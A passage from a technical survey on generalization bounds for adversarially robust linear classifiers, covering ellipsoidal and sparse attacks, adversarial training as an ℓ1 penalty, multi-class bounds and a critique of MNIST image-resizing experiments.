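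If K does not contain 0, the proof still works, but N becomes the difference between the largest and smallest dual norms in K. If every weight vector has ℓ2 norm 1, an ℓ2 attack lowers every classifier's margins by the same ε, so N is zero and R_adv equals R. The added term therefore depends only on how much the margin loss varies between classifiers. Fixing the ℓ2 norm helps much less against an ℓ∞ attack. Vectors with ℓ2 norm 1 have ℓ1 norms from 1 to √d, so at d = 784 N only falls from 28 to 27.

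### Ellipsoidal attacks

An ℓr attack treats all coordinates alike, but some features may be easier to alter than others. Vilucchio and colleagues study attacks in which the perturbation δ satisfies δᵀΣδ ≤ ε² for a positive definite matrix Σ. These perturbations fill an ellipsoid whose half-axes have lengths ε/√λᵢ, where λᵢ are the eigenvalues of Σ, so the attacker can move the input furthest along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.

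The dual norm is √(wᵀΣ⁻¹w). Over all weights with ‖w‖₂ ≤ W, its largest value is W/√λ_min. The added term is therefore at most

εW / (2√(n·λ_min)),

which is W/(2√n) times the longest half-axis. The other half-axes do not matter. Suppose that W = 1, n = 1,000 and d = 784, and that the attacker can move inputs by 0.1 in all directions but one and by 1 in the last. The added term is at most 0.016, the same as for an ℓ2 attack with radius 1 in every direction. An ℓ2 attack with radius 0.1 would give 0.0016.

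Vilucchio and colleagues prove only upper bounds, but the general result above gives the matching lower bounds.

They then let the limit on the weights have a shape of its own, wᵀAw ≤ W², where A has the same eigenvectors as Σ and eigenvalues αᵢ. The bound on the added term becomes

(εW/(2√n)) · √( max over i of 1/(λᵢαᵢ) ).

They recommend A = Σ⁻¹, which makes every product λᵢαᵢ equal to 1. This choice is the ellipsoidal counterpart of p = r*, because it limits the weights in the dual norm of the attack. In the example, it restricts the weight along the exposed direction to a tenth of W, and the bound falls from 0.016 to 0.0016.

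Comparing choices of A is meaningful only if its scale is fixed, because multiplying A by a large number shrinks the whole class and trivially lowers the bound. If either the sum of the αᵢ or the volume of the weight ellipsoid is fixed, the smallest product λᵢαᵢ is maximized when all the products are equal, which means that A is proportional to Σ⁻¹. This supports the recommendation, at least for the added term. However, if the exposed direction carries most of the information about the label, a good classifier may need a large weight there. Allowing that weight would require a W ten times as large, and the added term would return to 0.016.

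In all these cases, the attack subtracts the same amount from every example. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, study a case in which it does not. Their attacker paraphrases a text to change how a model classifies it, while a second model checks that the meaning stays close to the original. The classifier applies linear weights to a vector z that represents the text. For small changes, the attacker can move z approximately within an ellipsoid, and its shape differs from text to text. The worst-case margin is

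y(w·z + b) − η√( wᵀS(x)w ),

where η is the attacker's budget and the eigenvalues of S(x) are the squared half-axes of the ellipsoid at η = 1.

The sign-flip proof no longer gives a bound in terms of v, because the attack does not subtract a constant. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove instead that for ‖w‖₂ ≤ W the attack contributes at most a constant times

ηW√(t/n),

where t is the average over the sample of the trace of S(x), the sum of its eigenvalues. (Their bound also includes a term for the intercept.) They point out that the largest eigenvalue alone would not be enough when the attacker can exploit many independent directions.

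A construction with 2ⁿ coordinates, like the earlier one for p = 1, confirms this. Suppose that every eigenvalue of S(x) is 0 or 1, and that for each subset of the n examples the attacker can alter one coordinate in exactly those examples. Then for any outcome of the coin tosses, the attacker can alter some coordinate only in the examples with a minus sign. Putting all the weight W on that coordinate subtracts ηW from those examples and nothing from the others. If all the vectors z are zero and there is no intercept, the complexity is ½ηW for every n. The largest eigenvalue is always 1, so a bound that used only this eigenvalue and fell as 1/√n would be wrong.

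The trace can also greatly overstate the attack's effect. For a standard ℓ2 attack in 784 dimensions, S(x) is the identity matrix, whose trace is 784. The bound then contains a factor of √784 = 28, although the true dimension factor is 1. The bound is more useful when the paraphrases move z in only a few independent directions, since the trace is at most the number of those directions times the largest eigenvalue.

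### The linear bound since 2020

For ℓp-bounded weights and ℓr attacks, papers from 2024 to 2026 still rely on the theorem of Awasthi and colleagues. Vilucchio and colleagues restate its upper bound without improving it. In their 2024 paper, Xiao and colleagues write that it "further improved the linear bounds" of Khim and Loh and of Yin and colleagues, and they list no later linear result. Their 2026 paper on deep networks reproduces the linear bound with a method that does not need a formula for the best attack. Its new results are for networks with many layers, where no such formula is known.

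In the linear case, the upper and lower bounds differ by at most a factor of 2 for every attack norm, as they did for ℓ∞, so they leave little room for improvement. A sharper bound would have to use more information about the sample than its standard complexity.

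## Weights with bounded ℓ1 norm or few nonzero entries

If ‖w‖₁ ≤ W, an ℓ∞ attack of radius ε lowers a margin by at most εW, however many coordinates the input has. The dimension factor is 1, and the added term is at most

εW/(2√n).

With W = 1, n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this is 0.0016 in any dimension, compared with 0.044 for ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 and d = 784.

The earlier bound on the standard part, WM√(2 ln(2d)/n), still depends on d. Here M is the largest absolute entry of any input. For M = 1 and d = 784 the bound is 0.121, so the adversarial complexity is at most 0.123, and the attack accounts for about 1% of that total.

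The ℓ2 bound WB/√n, where B is the largest ℓ2 norm of any input, also applies to the standard part, because every vector with ‖w‖₁ ≤ W has ‖w‖₂ ≤ W. It is sometimes better than the bound with the logarithm. For B = 1, it gives 0.032. If every input entry is +1 or −1, however, B is 28 at d = 784 and the ℓ2 bound is 0.885, so the bound with the logarithm is much better.

### What the attack adds for p = 1

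The corrected formula for the best w becomes simple when p = 1, because the ℓq norm is then just the largest absolute entry. With u and v as before (the averages of σᵢyᵢxᵢ and of σᵢ),

sup [ w·u − εv‖w‖₁ ] = W( ‖u‖∞ − εv )₊.

Any number a satisfies a₊ = a + (−a)₊, and v has mean zero. Taking the mean over the random signs therefore gives

R_adv = R + W·E( εv − ‖u‖∞ )₊.

The attack raises the complexity only through draws in which εv exceeds ‖u‖∞. If the same coordinate of every input equals the label times a, with a ≥ ε, then ‖u‖∞ is at least ε|v| in every draw, and the attack adds nothing. The earlier sample, in which every input is its label times (1, 0, …, 0), is an example. For ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1, the sample's complexity is 0.025 with or without the attack, but for ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 and d = 784, the attack raises it from 0.025 to 0.049. If instead every input is zero, the attack adds the full T.

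### The factor can return through W

An ℓ1 class needs W = √d = 28 to contain the unit vector with 784 entries of 1/28. The bound on the added term is then 0.044, the same as for ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1.

The bound on the standard part gets worse. If the inputs have ℓ2 norm 1 and entries of equal size, M is 1/28, and the bound is 0.121 for the ℓ1 class with W = 28, compared with 0.032 for the ℓ2 class with W = 1. If some inputs have all their norm in a single entry, the better of the two bounds for the ℓ1 class is 0.885, which is 28 times the bound for the ℓ2 class.

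Rescaling the vector does not help. Dividing it by 28 brings its ℓ1 norm down to 1 but also divides its margins by 28. The margin bound contains the complexity divided by ρ, so only the ratio W/ρ matters. The attack contributes at most

εW/(ρ√n)

to the bound on the error rate, and the standard part contributes up to 2WM√(2 ln(2d)/n)/ρ. For W = 1, M = 1 and ρ = 0.5, these are 0.006 and 0.485.

Suppose that a classifier with ‖w‖₁ = W has clean margins of at least 2εW on the whole training set. Its worst-case margins are then at least εW, so we can set ρ = εW, and the attack contributes at most 1/√n = 0.032 to the bound for every W and d. But the standard part contributes up to (2M/ε) × 0.121, which is 2.4 for M = 1, and a bound above 1 is useless for an error rate. To get the standard part below 0.5, the worst-case margins would have to be at least about half of ‖w‖₁.

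An ℓ1 limit helps only if some good classifier has a small ℓ1 norm relative to its margins. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) also point out in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* that W may depend on d. They find that the best weight norm depends on how sparse the inputs and the true weights are.

### Few nonzero weights

Limiting the number of nonzero weights has a similar effect. If w has at most s nonzero entries and ‖w‖₂ ≤ W, Cauchy–Schwarz gives ‖w‖₁ ≤ W√s. A vector with s entries equal to W/√s and zeros elsewhere attains this bound, so √s replaces √d in the added term.

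The lower bound carries over too, because the s-sparse vectors with ‖w‖₂ ≤ W form a symmetric set that contains 0, which is all that the sign-flip proof of Awasthi and colleagues needs. Hence R_adv still lies between max{R, T} and R + T, with

T = ½ εW√s · E|v|.

For other norms, the dimension factor becomes max(1, s^(1 − 1/r − 1/p)), because an s-sparse vector effectively has only s coordinates. When p ≥ r*, the factor equals s^(1 − 1/r − 1/p). The table gives the upper bound on the added term for W = 1, n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1.

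| Attack norm | Weight norm | s = 10 | s = 784 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | p = 2 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| ℓ4 | p = 2 | 0.0028 | 0.0084 |
| ℓ∞ | p = 2 | 0.0050 | 0.044 |
| ℓ∞ | p = ∞ | 0.016 | 1.24 |

For p = 2 and an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1, keeping this bound below 0.01 requires 25s examples, or 250 when s = 10.

Choosing the s coordinates in advance, rather than letting the training algorithm pick them from all d, changes the standard part but not the added term. With entries of at most 1 and ten coordinates chosen in advance, the standard part is at most √(10/1,000) = 0.1. If training may pick any ten of 784, the sparse class lies inside the ℓ1 ball of radius √10, which gives a bound of √10 × 0.121 = 0.384 on the standard part.

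The weights don't need exact zeros either. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₁, so for a fixed ℓ2 norm the reduction depends on (‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂)². This ratio equals s for a vector with s equal nonzero entries. For 784 weights proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, it is about 32. Although none of these weights is zero, the attack removes about as much margin as it would from 32 equal weights with the same ℓ2 norm.

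### Zeros in the inputs

Zeros in the input x do not reduce T if the attacker is allowed to change them, as in the earlier example of the black border.

Coordinates that the attacker cannot alter do not count toward the norm that the attack subtracts from the margin. For example, if the attacker can alter only the 784 central pixels of a 56 × 56 image, the factor for p = 2 is √784 = 28 instead of √3,136 = 56.

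The calculation changes if the protected coordinates differ between examples, as they do when the attacker may alter only the nonzero pixels of each image. The attack then subtracts a different amount from each margin. Let vⱼ be the sum of σᵢ over the examples whose j-th coordinate the attacker can alter, divided by n. Splitting the supremum in two as before, the attack's share for p = 2 is at most

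εW · E‖(−v₁, …, −v_d)₊‖₂ ≤ εW√( k/(2n) ),

where k is the average number of alterable coordinates per example. The inequality holds because the positive part of −vⱼ has half the mean square of vⱼ. With k = 150, W = 1, n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.027, compared with 0.044 when all 784 pixels are open to attack.

For p = 1, the same restriction can make the bound larger. The norm in the last formula becomes a maximum over d random sums, and Massart's lemma gives a bound of εW√(2 ln(d + 1)/n), or 0.012 in the example. The bound for an attack on every pixel is only 0.0016, because that attack subtracts the same amount from every example and so produces a single random sum.

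An attacker might instead choose any k coordinates of each input and move each by up to ε. The best attack targets the coordinates with the largest absolute weights, which reduces the margin by ε times the sum of those k absolute weights. This reduction is again the same for every example, and for ‖w‖₂ ≤ W it is at most εW√k. Letting the attacker change ten pixels therefore gives the same added term as limiting w to ten nonzero weights.

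### Adversarial training as an ℓ1 penalty

Training against an ℓ∞ attack already pushes ‖w‖₁ down to some extent. For any loss φ that never increases with the margin, adversarial training minimizes

(1/n) Σ φ( yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε‖w‖₁ ).

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, derive this classification formula alongside their results on regression. An ordinary ℓ1 penalty would add λ‖w‖₁ to the average loss. Here ‖w‖₁ is inside each example's loss, so its weight depends on how steep the loss is at that example's margin. For small ε, the attacked loss is approximately

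average clean loss + ε‖w‖₁ · (average steepness of the loss),

as Xie and Huo (2024), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation*, show for a family of models that includes logistic regression. The logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−m)) has steepness 1/(1 + e^m) at margin m, which is 0.5 at margin 0 and 0.047 at margin 3. The penalty therefore gets weaker as the classifier becomes more confident on its training examples, whereas λ stays the same throughout.

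To see when a weight ends up at exactly zero, take a convex, differentiable φ and let gᵢ be its steepness at the worst-case margin of example i. Define

aⱼ = Σ gᵢyᵢxᵢⱼ / Σ gᵢ,

a weighted average of feature j multiplied by the label. Raising wⱼ slightly above zero changes the clean margin of example i at the rate yᵢxᵢⱼ, but it also lets the attacker remove ε more per unit of weight from every example. The loss falls only if aⱼ exceeds ε. Lowering wⱼ below zero helps only if aⱼ is less than −ε. So at the minimum, wⱼ is exactly zero whenever |aⱼ| < ε, and every feature with a nonzero weight has |aⱼ| = ε.

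An ℓ2 attack does not have this effect. As long as some other weight is nonzero, moving wⱼ slightly away from zero hardly changes ‖w‖₂, so even a weak correlation with the label gives feature j a nonzero weight.

If all the gᵢ are equal and n = 1,000, a feature that is +1 or −1 at random, independent of the label, has an aⱼ with a standard deviation of 0.032. An ε of 0.1 is 3.2 standard deviations, and the chance that |aⱼ| exceeds it is about 0.2%. Out of 784 such features, one or two would exceed ε by chance. But if the loss is still steep on only 100 examples, the standard deviation rises to 0.1 and the chance to 32%. The same attack is therefore much less effective at removing useless features once most training examples have large margins.

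### How large ε has to be

Xie and Huo study what happens as n grows while the dimension stays fixed and ε shrinks like 1/n^γ. The threshold condition makes their results easy to follow, since aⱼ for an irrelevant feature is of order 1/√n:

- For γ above 1/2, ε becomes much smaller than the noise in aⱼ. The attack no longer has any effect in the limit, and the weights behave as in ordinary training.
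- For γ = 1/2, ε and the noise are of the same order. An irrelevant weight is exactly zero with a probability that stays above 0, but training can still keep irrelevant features.

When γ is below 1/2, training can produce exact zeros in the limit, and the probability of finding exactly the right set of features can approach 1. Xie and Huo conclude otherwise, ruling out the first for γ below 1/2 and the second for every γ. Suppose the irrelevant features have mean zero and are independent of the label and the other features. If we first train without them, their aⱼ are of order 1/√n, which is far below ε for large n, so adding them back leaves their weights at exactly zero with probability approaching 1. The relevant weights stay nonzero because ε still tends to 0. This is consistent with Xie and Huo's limit formula, which gives the irrelevant weights a fixed value of zero in this case. Correlated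 features can still cause errors.

But a larger ε also shrinks the useful weights. One of Xie and Huo's simulations uses a logistic model with ten features, only two of which have nonzero true weights (0.3 and 0.1). With 10,000 examples, the ℓ2 distance between the trained and true weights was 0.092 for ε = n^(−1/3), 0.032 for ε = n^(−1/2) and 0.082 for ε = 1/n. With 1,000 examples, the largest ε gave the smallest distance, 0.122, compared with 0.189 and 0.316 for the other two.

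Xie and Huo also propose a two-step method. The first step is ordinary training, which gives weights ŵ. The second is adversarial training in which the attacker may move coordinate j by up to ε/|ŵⱼ|, so features with small first-step weights face a much stronger attack. They prove that this method finds the right set of features with probability approaching 1 for any γ between 0 and 1. In the simulation with 10,000 examples, the distance fell to 0.014. However, the second step trains against a different attack from the one the classifier has to withstand, so the method is better suited to finding relevant features than to defence.

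### Results for regression

Most of the theory linking attacks to ℓ1 penalties concerns regression, where y is a number and the loss is usually the squared error. The standard method for sparse regression is the Lasso, which minimizes the average squared error plus λ‖w‖₁ and typically sets many weights to exactly zero.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, showed that the Lasso is itself a defence against an attack. Let X be the matrix with one row per example and one column per feature. The attacker may add to each column j any vector with ℓ2 norm at most cⱼ. By the triangle inequality, this raises the ℓ2 norm of the errors by at most Σcⱼ|wⱼ|. The attacker can achieve the full increase by moving every column along the direction of the current error vector, with the sign that makes the error longer. The worst case is therefore exactly

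‖y − Xw‖₂ + Σ cⱼ|wⱼ|.

With equal cⱼ, minimizing this gives the same solutions as the Lasso for a suitable λ.

This attacker has a budget for each feature across the whole sample, whereas the attacker in the classification results has a budget for each example. Moving every entry of a column by at most ε changes the column by at most ε√n in ℓ2 norm. An ℓ1 penalty with cⱼ = ε√n therefore covers every ℓ∞ attack of radius ε on the separate examples, but also attacks that put a feature's whole budget on a few examples.

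When the attacker has a budget ε for each example, the worst-case squared error is ( |y − w·x| + ε‖w‖₁ )². Expanding the square and averaging gives

average squared error + 2ε‖w‖₁ · (average absolute error) + ε²‖w‖₁².

As in classification, the strength of the penalty depends on how well the model fits. If the loss is the absolute error instead, the attack adds exactly ε‖w‖₁ to the loss on every example, so adversarial training is the same as training with an ordinary ℓ1 penalty. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) includes this among its cases of exact equivalence.

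Ribeiro and colleagues compared adversarial training with squared error to the Lasso on data from 442 diabetes patients with ten features each. As they varied ε and λ, the two methods produced almost the same sequence of weights. The methods differ when there are more features than examples. Adversarial training then fits the training data perfectly for every ε below a positive threshold, and among all perfect fits it finds one with the smallest ℓ1 norm. Reducing ε further below the threshold therefore has no effect, and the resulting weights may fit noise. The Lasso approaches such a fit only as λ goes to zero. In a test on predicting a wheat trait from 1,000 genetic features, adversarial training with a well-tuned ε did much better than the perfect fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm.

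Xie and Huo (2024), in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, give a guarantee for the case where the true weights are s-sparse and d is larger than n. They choose ε proportional to √(ln d/n). They also assume a restricted eigenvalue condition, which roughly means that no small group of features is close to redundant. The average squared prediction error on the training inputs is then of order

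s ln d / n,

which is the best rate that any method can achieve, up to a logarithmic factor. Ribeiro and colleagues had proved a rate of order √(ln d/n) without assuming sparsity.

The choice of ε and the logarithm in the standard complexity for p = 1 both come from the largest of d random averages, which is of order √(ln d/n). To keep out irrelevant features, ε has to exceed this maximum. But the constant in Xie and Huo's theorem is so large that, for n = 1,000 and d = 10,000, their ε is about half the typical size of an input entry. An attack that people cannot notice would usually be much weaker, so the theorem does not show that training against a realistic attack finds the right features.

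### When the training data are separable

In classification, adversarial training can fail to favour sparse weights if some classifier labels every training example correctly under attack. Multiplying its weights by ever larger constants then brings the logistic loss under attack towards zero without reaching it, so no w minimises the loss, and the direction of the weights depends on the training algorithm.

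For example, suppose two features both equal the label and ε = 0.1. The weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both have ℓ1 norm 1 and a worst-case margin of 0.9, so they have the same attacked loss. Gradient descent from zero gives the two features equal weights.

Tsilivis and colleagues prove a general version of this for the exponential loss and very small training steps. Gradient descent converges in direction to the weights with the smallest ℓ2 norm that classify every attacked training example correctly. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, leads to the smallest ℓ1 norm instead. In their simulations with Gaussian data and ℓ∞ attacks, coordinate descent had the smaller robust generalization gap. The ε‖w‖₁ term in the loss therefore doesn't guarantee a small ℓ1 norm relative to the margin, and Yin and colleagues add a separate ℓ1 penalty in their experiments on digit recognition.

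*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) extends the link to classifiers with one hidden layer, using a training objective closely related to adversarial training. In the limit where the number of examples n and the width of the network grow while ε shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, training yields a classifier with the lowest possible clean loss. Among such classifiers, it favours a small average ℓ1 norm of the output's gradient with respect to the input. For a linear classifier this gradient is w, and the quantity to minimize becomes ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂, where α is the limiting ratio of the weight-decay strength to ε.

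*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that penalties which concentrate a network's weights in a few groups, a form of sparsity, make the network less robust. Adding an ℓ1 penalty on individual weights could offset this harm, but it did not offset the harm from penalties that favour low-rank weight matrices.

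## Ten-class digit recognition at three image sizes

With K classes, a linear classifier has one weight vector per class, w₁, …, w_K. It gives class k the score w_k·x and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class y minus the highest score among the others. To cause an error, an attacker only has to lift one rival class k above y. Between those two classes the classifier acts like a binary one with weights w_y − w_k, so an ℓ∞ attack removes ε‖w_y − w_k‖₁. The worst-case margin is

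min over k ≠ y of [ (w_y − w_k)·x − ε‖w_y − w_k‖₁ ].

Yin and colleagues bound the error rate under attack when every class has ‖w_k‖p ≤ W. For any fixed ρ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate of every such classifier is at most the fraction of training examples with a worst-case margin of ρ or less, plus

(2WK/ρ) · [ ε√K d^(1/q)/√n + Σ_y E‖u_y‖q ] + 3 √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

Here u_y is the sum of σᵢxᵢ over the training examples with label y, divided by n. The dimension factor d^(1/q) is the same as for two classes. The new factor is K√K, which is 31.6 for ten classes.

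This makes the bound very large. With W = 1, n = 1,000, ε = 0.1, ρ = 0.5, p = 2 and d = 784, the attack adds 11.2 to it, compared with 0.177 for two classes. Reducing the attack's contribution to below 0.1 would take 12.5 million examples. Even with no attacker, the remaining terms can total more than 4 for images of ℓ2 norm 1. So the theorem gives some indication of how the error might scale, but none of its size in a problem like this.

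### Where the factor K√K comes from

The proof handles each class k separately. Let h_k be the worst-case margin of the correct class over class k, and set h_k = ρ for examples whose correct label is k. The ramp loss is zero at ρ, so these values have no effect, and the attacked loss is the largest of the K ramp losses of h₁, …, h_K. The complexity of a maximum is at most the sum of the K separate complexities, which produces the factor K in the bound.

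For a fixed k, we can group the training examples by label. Examples with label y share the same difference w_y − w_k, whose ℓp norm is at most 2W, and the attack reduces their margins by the same amount. Each group is therefore a binary problem with n_y examples, in which the attack contributes at most a constant times εW d^(1/q)√n_y/n. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the √n_y sum to at most √(Kn), which gives the extra factor of √K. The sum equals √(Kn) when the classes are equally large.

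A small error in the last step of the proof drops the factor of 2 that multiplies the complexity in the margin bound, so the argument gives 4WK/ρ instead of 2WK/ρ. This doesn't affect the added term, because the saving described earlier for two classes (the attack only helps to match signs when minus signs are in the majority) halves it again.

Yin and colleagues give no lower bound for K classes. They claim the dimension dependence only "for the generalization upper bound that we obtain". But the argument for two classes can be adapted to show that the factor d^(1/q) is real. Let a be the vector with every entry equal to W/d^(1/p), whose ℓ1 norm is W d^(1/q). Give the first class the weights a and every other class −a. Each example then has a rival whose weights differ from those of the correct class by 2a or −2a. If reversing all the weights turns the worst-case margin g into g', the clean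 parts of the margin over that rival cancel in the sum, so

g + g' ≤ −4εW d^(1/q).

For at least one of the two classifiers, the root mean square of the worst-case margins over the sample is therefore at least 2εW d^(1/q). The class also contains the classifier with all weights zero, whose margins are all zero. Choosing the better of the two for each draw of random signs, and applying Khintchine's inequality, shows that the complexity of the worst-case margins is at least

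εW d^(1/q) / √(2n)

for every sample and every K. What remains open is whether the factor K√K is needed on top of this. The proof is generous in at least one place, since it lets each group pick its own difference w_y − w_k even though all the groups share the vector w_k.

### Later bounds with fewer factors of K

Without an attacker, generalization bounds can grow much more slowly with the number of classes K than K√K. *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds for Multi-class Classification* (Lei, Dogan and colleagues, 2017) reduces the dependence from √K to logarithmic for a standard multi-class linear method, the support vector machine of Crammer and Singer.

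Khim and Loh credit Yin and colleagues with the first multi-class bounds under adversarial attack. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) reports that Khim and Loh later extended their own method to K classes, which added a factor of K. The 2018 paper's own bound has no explicit dependence on K.

Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022), in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, reduce the dependence to a logarithm by a different route. They replace the attacker's continuous range of perturbations with a finite grid and add a copy of every training example for each grid point. A known bound for ordinary classifiers then applies to the enlarged sample, and this bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the sample's size. But the number of points in a d-dimensional grid is exponential in d, so the square root of its logarithm is of order √d. This multiplies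 the √d that an ℓ∞ attack already brings for p = 2, so the bound grows like d instead of √d.

The two results also limit the weights differently. Mustafa and colleagues cap the ℓ2 norm of all the weights taken together, which is W√K for K vectors of ℓ2 norm W. After this adjustment, their bound grows like √K·d, up to logarithms, and that of Yin and colleagues grows like K√K·√d. The older bound, from Yin and colleagues, is smaller when K is below √d, the same threshold that Mustafa and colleagues give. The experiments below use ten classes, and √d is 14, 28 and 56 at the three image sizes, so the newer bound is no improvement here. It is more useful with thousands of classes, or with attacks that have few degrees of freedom. Rotating and shearing an image takes only four parameters, for example, and the dimension then appears only inside logarithms.

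### The two experiments

Yin and colleagues tested their theory on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits stored as 28 × 28 images. They trained ten-class linear classifiers by minimizing

average attacked loss + λ · (sum of the absolute values of all the weights).

The loss was cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct digit. Each run used only 1,000 random training images to make the generalization gap easier to see. The gap was accuracy on attacked training images minus accuracy on attacked test images.

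The first experiment by Yin and colleagues varied ε and λ, with ten runs for each pair. Their plot shows ε from 0 to 0.03 and λ at 0, 0.001 and 0.002. The gap shrank as λ increased, and they found the same trend in a four-layer neural network trained on the whole MNIST training set.

The second experiment set λ = 0 and compared images with 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels, for ε from 0 to 0.015. To make the large images, Yin and colleagues replaced each pixel of value a with a 2 × 2 block of pixels of value a/2. To make the small ones, they merged each 2 × 2 block with values a, b, c and d into a single pixel of value √(a² + b² + c² + d²). Both steps preserve each image's ℓ2 norm, which they say makes the comparison fair. The gap grew with the number of pixels, and they conclude that robust generalization is harder in higher dimensions.

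### Enlarging the images doubles the attack

A pixel of brightness 0.8 becomes four pixels of brightness 0.4. For a linear classifier, the only change is that ε, the amount the attacker can still move each pixel, is now twice as large relative to the pixel's brightness.

Let v be a weight vector for the enlarged images, and let wⱼ be half the sum of the four weights in block j. The four pixels in the block all equal xⱼ/2, so together they contribute wⱼxⱼ to the score, and v gives the enlarged image the same score as w gives the original. The attack on the enlarged image removes ε‖v‖₁ from the margin. Since the absolute values of four numbers add up to at least the absolute value of their sum,

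ε‖v‖₁ ≥ 2ε‖w‖₁.

The two sides are equal if all four weights in each block are wⱼ/2. So a classifier on the enlarged images under an attack of radius ε does at best as well as the corresponding w on the original images under an attack of radius 2ε, and it does equally well when each weight is spread evenly over its block. With ten classes, the same holds for every difference w_y − w_k. An ℓ2 limit on the weights doesn't change this, because ‖w‖₂ is never larger than ‖v‖₂ and spreading the weights evenly leaves the ℓ2 norm unchanged.

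The equivalence holds throughout training as well as for the best classifier. If training starts with all weights at zero, the four pixels of a block always have the same attacked value, xⱼ/2 + ε or xⱼ/2 − ε, so gradient descent changes their weights by equal amounts. Half the sum of these changes is proportional to xⱼ ± 2ε and matches the update for the original pixel under the doubled attack with the same step size. Given the same training images in the same order, the two runs would have the same training accuracy, test accuracy and gap at every step.

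Apart from random variation between runs, the curve for 3,136 pixels must therefore be the curve for 784 pixels with the ε axis compressed by a factor of 2. The problem with the large images at ε = 0.015 is the same as with the originals at ε = 0.03, where the first experiment ended, so that experiment's curve for λ = 0 already contained the whole new curve.

This fits the theory for p = 2, where the added term is proportional to ε√d. But it also means that the comparison can't separate the effect of dimension from that of attack strength. It shows that the gap grows when the attack gets stronger, which experiments on the original images alone could have shown.

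An ℓ1 limit on the weights would not have prevented the effect. Spreading a weight over its block doubles the ℓ1 norm, so a classifier with ‖v‖₁ ≤ W has only half the margins possible on the original images, and the added term divided by ρ doubles. Similarly, training on the enlarged images with an attack ε and a penalty λ is equivalent to training on the originals with 2ε and 2λ.

### Adding pixels without strengthening the attack

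The black border from the earlier example is a cleaner test because it doubles the added term for p = 2, as the enlargement does, but leaves the original pixels unchanged. Weights on the border contribute nothing to the clean score and only let the attacker remove more margin. Setting them to zero so never lowers a worst-case margin, and gradient descent that starts from zero leaves them there. The trained classifier and the gap are the same as without the border. Of these two ways of quadrupling d, only the enlargement, which strengthens the attack relative to the image, increases the gap.

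Another option is to copy each pixel four times without halving its value. The ℓ2 norm of the image then doubles. By the same calculation, an attack of radius ε on the large image is equivalent to an attack of radius ε on the original, so the number of pixels has no effect on how well the best linear classifier can do.

A theorem in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends this to all classifiers, including neural networks, for ℓ2 attacks. If each pixel becomes a b × b block of identical pixels, the radius needed to fool every classifier with a given probability grows by a factor of b, as does the ℓ2 norm of the image. The proof applies classifiers for large images to small ones by copying each pixel into a block, and classifiers for small images to large ones by averaging each block. Consistent with the theorem, each doubling of the image side in the paper's experiments (from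 28 to 56 to 112 pixels) doubled the perturbation that adversarially trained networks could withstand. Networks with ordinary training, however, became much easier to fool as the images grew. The paper attributes this to a weakness of the training process, since the theorem rules out a fundamental limit due to image size.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, had made a similar point about linear classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that many tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the score when the dimension is high. Tanay and Griffin objected that the clean score also grows with the dimension, so the ratio of the change to the clean score stays the same. They trained linear support vector machines to tell 3s from 7s at 28 × 28 and at 200 × 200 pixels, creating the large images by interpolation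 and adding a little noise to every pixel at both sizes. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7% on clean images. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took a perturbation of ℓ2 norm 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both amount to a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

Unlike copied or interpolated pixels, though, the extra pixels in a real higher-resolution photograph carry new information. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, consider the pixel-copying test too simple to settle the matter. They shrank high-resolution images to a range of sizes and attacked neural networks at each size. Attacks became easier as the resolution rose, even for networks designed to be robust. They leave open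 whether the cause lies in the images or in the design of the networks. Their experiments measure how easily an attack succeeds, not the gap between training and test accuracy, so they don't support the conclusion that Yin and colleagues drew from the enlarged digits. They do suggest that the neat scaling found with copied pixels may not carry over to networks given images with real detail.

### The small images are a different data set

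The step from 784 pixels down to 196 would be the same calculation in reverse if every 2 × 2 block had four equal pixels, since four pixels of value a become one pixel of value 2a. But the pixels in a block differ at the edge of a pen stroke, and there the square root has an effect that no linear classifier on the original image can reproduce. A block with one pixel of value a and three black ones becomes a single pixel of value a, wherever the bright pixel was. A block with two pixels of value a and two black ones becomes a pixel of value 1.41a, not the 2a that adding them would give.

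Replacing each block with (a + b + c + d)/2 would have been easier to interpret. A classifier on these small images is equivalent to one on the originals with equal weights within each block, and an attack of radius 2ε on a small image has the same effect as an attack of radius ε on the original. At any given attack radius, the problem on the small images would therefore be the original problem with half that radius and a restricted set of classifiers. This formula does not preserve the ℓ2 norm of blocks with unequal pixels, which is presumably why Yin and colleagues did not use it.

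With the square root, several changes between 784 and 196 pixels could affect the gap. At 196 pixels, the attack is weaker relative to the brightest pixels, the images have lost some detail, and the classifier has 1,960 weights to fit instead of 7,840. Without an attacker (ε = 0), the curves for 784 and 3,136 pixels have to meet, but the curve for 196 pixels could still differ from them.

### A smaller gap can come with a larger error

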